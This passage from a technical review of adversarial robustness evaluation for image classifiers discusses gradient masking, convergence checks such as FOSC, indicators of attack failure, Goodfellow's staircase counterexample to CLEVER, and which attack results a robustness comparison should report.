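A low value means the gradient at the picture points in a different direction from the change that many smaller steps find. A related measure, PGD collinearity, is the average cosine between the changes at successive PGD steps. Both measures fell as the gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under AutoAttack grew, and they take much less computation than AutoAttack.

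Neither measures robustness, though. The undefended network had a cosine of 0.06 and the FGSM-trained one 0.07, so a low value alone does not identify a defence that masks its gradient. A network with a high value can also have weak robustness. One network, trained with a penalty on how strongly its outputs change with the input, had a cosine of 0.67 but an accuracy of 10% under AutoAttack. Gomes adds that the values depend on the network's design and should be compared with those of a robust network of the same design.

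Durgule's two PGD-trained networks give another reason for caution about inferring robustness from well-aligned gradients. Early in attacks with a budget of 0.1, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for one network and 0.198 for the other, yet their robust accuracies at that budget were similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. At a budget of 0.2, the network with the better-aligned gradients had a robust accuracy of 8.35%, compared with 68.24% for the other.

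*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) instead checks whether the attack has converged, using the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an attacked picture $x'$ and an L∞ budget of ε, this is the largest further rise in loss that the slope predicts within the budget:

$$\text{FOSC}(x') = ε\,\lVert \nabla_x L(x') \rVert_1 - (x'-x)^{\top} \nabla_x L(x')$$

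This measure is zero when every pixel has moved by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss, according to its gradient entry. A large value means that the attack stopped while the gradient still showed a way to increase the loss. The paper also trained networks ten times at each setting and flagged runs where accuracy under 10-step PGD was well above accuracy under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, the same settings produced overestimated robustness with some random seeds and not with others. A plot of one trained network may therefore not represent the training method.

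### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six automatic checks, each linked to a way of repairing the attack:

| Indicator | It triggers when | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or its computation fails | approximate the faulty component |
| Unstable predictions | the loss varies by 10% or more very close to the picture | average the gradient |
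| Silent success | an earlier step fooled the network but the last did not | keep the best result |
| Incomplete optimisation | the loss was still improving at the end | change the number or size of steps |
| Transfer failure | the attack fools a substitute but not the defended network | include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even without a budget | change the loss |

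The second indicator gives a number for the roughness that a plot may show. It compares the loss $L_0$ at the picture with the losses $L_i$ at $s = 100$ random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

At this distance, a typical pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by less than a hundredth of a brightness level. The indicator can detect fine roughness and randomness, but it can easily miss a smooth bump halfway along an FGSM step.

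"Silent success" is a programming error. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last point on the path, even if an earlier point had already fooled the network.

They then re-evaluated published defences on 100 pictures each. The table compares their repaired attacks with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They ran AutoPGD once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a margin loss that does not depend on the size of the logits.

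| Defence | Original result | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

For ensemble diversity, running the attack for 100 steps instead of 10 was enough to fix it. k-Winners-Take-All has a very noisy loss surface, and the instability indicator triggered on all ten pictures checked. Repairing that attack included averaging over 2,000 noisy copies of the picture. Two indicators still triggered afterwards, so even the 9% accuracy measured with the repaired attack may be too high.

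No indicator triggered for an undefended network or an adversarially trained one, which had robust accuracies of 0% and 48% respectively. The unconstrained attack failed on some pictures for each of the six other networks that Pintor and colleagues tested, most of them from RobustBench. They called these evaluations unreliable, but other results suggest that the error can be small. For Carmon and colleagues' network, the unconstrained attack failed on three or four of ten pictures, depending on the loss, while Gomes's unlimited PGD attack fooled it on every picture. In earlier tests by Sriramanan and colleagues, the network's robust accuracy was 61.86% under 100-step PGD and 59.56% under their strongest attack. The indicator was a good reason to recheck the evaluation, but in this case the original figure was only a few points too high.

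Pintor and colleagues also warn that if no indicator triggers, a different attack may still succeed, just as software can pass all its tests and still contain bugs.

### A staircase that fools the CLEVER score

Some measures try to avoid attacks altogether. The CLEVER score estimates how far an attacker must move a picture to change the network's answer. It computes gradients at random points near the picture and uses them to estimate $K$, the steepest slope of the margin $m$ between the top label and another. The margin cannot reach zero within a distance of

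$$\frac{m}{K}$$

With a margin of 2 and a steepest slope of 10, the safe distance is 0.2. If the sampling misses the steepest places and gives a slope of 1, the score rises to 2 although the network is no safer.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructs an extreme case. Take an undefended network $g$ and round each pixel value up to the next of $c$ levels before passing the picture to it:

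$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

With $c = 255$, $h$ leaves the pixel values of an 8-bit image unchanged, so every 8-bit adversarial example for $g$ also fools $f$. But $h$ is flat between its jumps, so randomly sampled gradients are almost certain to be zero, and CLEVER gives $f$ an extremely high robustness score.

CLEVER is meant only for functions whose slope is bounded, which rules out a staircase. Goodfellow answers this objection by replacing each jump with a narrow ramp. If the ramps take up a fraction $r$ of each step, their slope is $1/r$. Narrowing the ramps therefore raises the maximum slope but makes samples less likely to land on it. If $r$ is about three billionths, there is a 99% chance that no pixel value in 1,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 picture lands on a ramp.

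Other gradient-based measures also fail on the staircase. FOSC is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it would indicate perfect convergence even for an attack that had not moved. The local linearity measure compares the predicted and actual changes in loss. These differ greatly here, but the PGD search usually used to compute the measure would fail because the gradient is zero.

A loss plot can reveal this problem because its heights are calculated without the gradient. Along a direction taken from another network, the loss of $f$ would rise in much the same way as the loss of $g$, while the calculated gradient of $f$ stayed at zero.

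### How the attack loss changes the surface

The results for defensive distillation and Turning a Weakness into a Strength show that neither loss is always better. If $z_j$ is the logit for label $j$, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\, \nabla_x z_j$$

The network determines the gradient of each logit, and the loss determines how much weight that gradient gets. Changing the loss can therefore change the height, slope and local maxima of the surface without moving the decision boundaries.

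Sriramanan and colleagues use this freedom in their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack, or GAMA. With $p(x)$ as the list of probabilities for a picture and $x'$ as its altered version, the attack maximises

$$\max_{j \neq y} p_j(x') - p_y(x') + λ\,\lVert p(x') - p(x) \rVert^2$$

The gradient of the last term is

$$2λ \sum_j \big(p_j(x') - p_j(x)\big)\, \nabla_x p_j(x')$$

so labels whose probabilities have already moved a long way get more weight, which helps the attack keep going in a promising direction. At the original picture, this gradient is zero, and the attack starts from a randomly altered copy. It then reduces λ to zero, so the extra term guides the early steps without changing the final goal.

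The plots illustrate how GAMA's extra term smooths the loss surface, but they do not demonstrate that the term is useful, because ordinary PGD already reduced an FGSM-trained network to 0% accuracy. The evidence that it is useful comes from attacks on ten adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, where a single 100-step run of GAMA gave robust accuracies 2.1 to 5.4 percentage points lower than 100-step PGD.

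The loss used in training also affects the surface. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) studied label smoothing, which trains a network to give the true label a probability below 1. With a smoothing factor of 0.75 and ten labels, the target is 0.25 for the true label and about 0.083 for each of the others. A network that matches these targets exactly classifies the input correctly, but its cross-entropy loss is 1.39. A plot of the loss could make it look much closer to failure than an ordinary network, so it is useful to plot the margin as well.

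Naseer and colleagues combined strong label smoothing with FGSM training from large random starts. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0% to about 75% as they increased the smoothing. Their formula does not support their claim that smoothing always weakens the gradients used in training. If the true label has a predicted probability of 0.9, the gradient for its logit is 0.1 in size without smoothing and 0.65 with it. Their attack results are much stronger evidence of masking than this argument.

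The attack uses as a guide a second network, called a surrogate, whose gradients are not masked. It searches for changes to a picture that make the defended network's logits similar to the surrogate's logits on the same altered picture, and different from the logits the defended network gave for the original picture. All the networks in this table used label smoothing.

| Training | PGD, 100 steps | Margin attack, 100 steps | Surrogate-guided, 50 steps |
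|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| Feature Scattering, CIFAR-10 | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
| FGSM with strong smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Feature Scattering, CIFAR-100 | 42.0% | 24.6% | 1.1% |

Smoothing caused little masking in the PGD-trained network, so masking also depends on the attack used in training. Naseer and colleagues say that defences like Feature Scattering generally pass Athalye and colleagues' tests, but some of their own results contradict this. On CIFAR-100, Square Attack lowered Feature Scattering's accuracy to 24.7%, while AutoPGD with cross-entropy left it at 44.8%. The black-box attack did better than the gradient attack, which is a sign of masking that barely appeared in Gomes's SPSA test on CIFAR-10.

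### A smooth plot checked against nine attacks

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) reports a loss plot alongside many other checks. The defence runs an adversarially trained network twice, first to guess the label and then with the neurons that matter little for that label switched off. It adds random noise to the picture in the first run, because an attacker could otherwise defeat the defence by causing a wrong guess.

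The plotted surface, along the signed gradient and a direction at right angles to it, is smooth. Kulkarni and Weng conclude that even a brute-force search of the budget would find no higher loss than the gradient direction does, but a plot of two directions cannot establish that. Their other checks on the same CIFAR-10 network are more informative:

| Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
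|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 52.50% | 54.81% |
| AutoAttack with more steps and restarts | 52.45% | 53.87% |
| Square Attack | 59.23% | 61.76% |
| AutoAttack, budget of 32/255 | 0.52% | 0.71% |
| Worst result of nine attacks on each picture | 52.45% | 53.36% |

Square Attack did worse than AutoAttack, and a large budget brought accuracy almost to zero, so two of the usual signs of gradient masking are absent. But the defence's gain shrank from 2.31 points under AutoAttack to 0.91 points under nine attacks combined. Six of the nine used adversarial examples made on the network without the defence.

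Results on a larger network show why those six matter. Without the random noise, the defence appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.17% to 59.00%. Under the nine attacks, accuracy was 56.12% both with and without the defence, so the gain disappeared. With the noise, a gain of 1.34 points remained. A natural further test would add the same noise while making adversarial examples on the underlying network, so that the examples fool the first run more reliably.

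### What a comparison should report

Recent guidance puts more emphasis on checking the attack itself. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) identifies mismatched networks, unverified attack code and unequal amounts of computation as common causes of misleading results. Its benchmark ranks attack implementations under the same conditions. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* repeats earlier advice to use adaptive and varied attacks and check that they have converged.

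*Auto-ART* recommends screening for masking with FOSC before running attacks that take a lot of compute. It reports that 92% of the configurations its screening flagged were masked, but this figure does not measure how many masked networks the screening missed. It also recommends reporting the worst result across different measures of perturbation size, which in its tests was 23.5 percentage points below the average.

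A comparison of a normal and a defended network should report:

1. The accuracy of both networks on unaltered pictures, the number of test pictures, and the perturbation budget with its pixel scale.
2. The plot's directions, window, clipping, plotted quantity and vertical scale, and how the researcher chose the pictures.
3. Accuracy under FGSM and PGD, with enough steps, step sizes and random starts to show that further increases make little difference.
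4. Accuracy at several budgets, including one large enough to bring it to zero.
5. Results for at least two attack losses, one of them based on the logit margin.
6. Results for a black-box attack and for adversarial examples transferred from the normal network and from a version without the defensive component.
7. For a random defence, the number of runs averaged at each attack step and the number of tries the attacker gets.
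8. The share of pictures that survive every attack, and how much it varies between training runs.
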